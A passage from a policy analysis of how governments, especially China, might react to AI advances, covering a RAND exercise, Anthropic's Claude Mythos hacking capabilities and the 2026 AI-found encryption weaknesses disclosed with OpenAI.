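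RAND also ran an exercise about a rival's sudden push for AGI, described in *Infinite Potential*. Participants first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked the US government for support. The participants emphasised learning more about advanced AI at home and abroad, building the government's expertise and finding ways to work with the companies. These were cautious priorities for people who had just heard that China might have AGI within a year. But the second turn put the United States ahead, so the exercise couldn't show how they would have reacted to falling behind.

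### Claude Mythos and the encryption warnings

Two announcements in 2026 gave foreign governments real reasons to wonder what American AI could do. In April, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of the model's hacking ability. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* said the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself. It also reported that researchers had used the model to improve attacks on two encryption methods, though neither attack affected systems in use.

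A foreign intelligence agency could read Anthropic's claims about Mythos but would have had trouble testing them. Even independent researchers found the model hard to judge. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. That month Anthropic released a similar model for general use, with safeguards, which outsiders could examine. By September the hacking ability of top models was leading Beijing to reconsider AI's dangers, according to AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*.

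The second case was more confusing. It unfolded over six days:

| Date | Announcement |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic reports that unreleased models have found a theoretical attack on new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. Independent cryptographers say the attack isn't practical. |
| 2 December | The US National Security Agency (NSA) tells operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to those new standards. It says AI companies have disclosed discoveries that affect encryption now in use. |
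| 2 December | The NSA and two other US bodies say there is no "immediate and widespread threat". |
| 2 December | Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, urge everyone to adopt the new standards as soon as possible. |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI say that they made the discoveries the NSA mentioned. |

In the joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to reveal. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses weren't an immediate threat to the public and didn't affect the new standards.

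Outsiders struggled to judge how serious the problem was. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and called the matter "a big deal". He told people to assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main families of public-key encryption. The Financial Times reported that the discoveries did not break RSA-2048, a widely used version. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to Anthropic's paper of 30 November, a natural guess at the time. Three days later the companies said the discoveries were unrelated to that paper. Reuters couldn't immediately reconcile the two government statements of 2 December, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026).

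Markets reacted before anyone outside a small circle knew the facts. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that bitcoin, whose payments depend on elliptic-curve cryptography, fell sharply while shares in cybersecurity companies rose sharply. On 5 December bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700, then fell back the same afternoon. A US official told reporters that people didn't have to hoard food.

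Governments and companies were hurrying to adopt the new standards. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their move by several years, to the first half of 2027. An executive order earlier in the year had already moved the deadline for US federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was real but saw no immediate threat, and its chief executive advised most users to take a "measured approach".

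No government is known to have escalated by raising an alert, moving forces or threatening anyone because of Mythos or the encryption discoveries. That is evidence against the idea that any alarming news about a rival's AI will provoke a military response, but it is limited. The United States and China were not in a crisis at the time, and a government might keep its first countermeasures secret.

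### What Beijing has said

Xinhua, China's state news agency, covered the NSA's warning the next day in *美政府呼吁升级加密系统以防AI破解* (2026), a report on the American call to upgrade encryption. No Chinese ministry is known to have commented on the discoveries by 6 December.

In an earlier dispute about future AI, Britain's cybersecurity agency judged it "highly likely" in an annual report that China would routinely use AI for hacking by 2028. On 4 November the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called this a speculative accusation and a pretext to hold back China's AI, and said the risks needed new rules made at the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *China expresses grave concern over speculative accusation brought by UK* (2026). As in the theory of preventive war, the British were worried about what a rival's AI would do in two years, but the dispute remained verbal.

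Beijing's fears about AI are partly domestic. In September China's minister of state security described six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Cowhig (2026), who translates Chinese official texts, says the ministry also warned that AI could help make weapons and spy on China, and that cheap, persuasive AI-written text could weaken the Communist Party's hold on power. China still plans to advance in every area of AI. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, which should make a decisive Chinese lead a less urgent fear in Washington.

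The encryption discoveries could worry Chinese officials more than US officials. Chinese officials can't tell from the joint statement how long the US government has known about the weaknesses or whether they affect China's military communications. Withholding the details protects everyone who still uses the weak encryption, but it may also lead a rival to assume the worst.

Chinese forces can respond by changing their encryption. American spies would lose some information, but this is much safer than dispersing missile launchers because it wouldn't look like preparation for an attack. The change could take years, though. If the United States can read Chinese messages in the meantime, some officials may want to use that advantage in a crisis before it disappears, much as RAND expects a state to be more tempted to fight for a monopoly it already has. No public evidence suggests that anyone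 in Washington is planning this, but Chinese leaders would have to consider the possibility.
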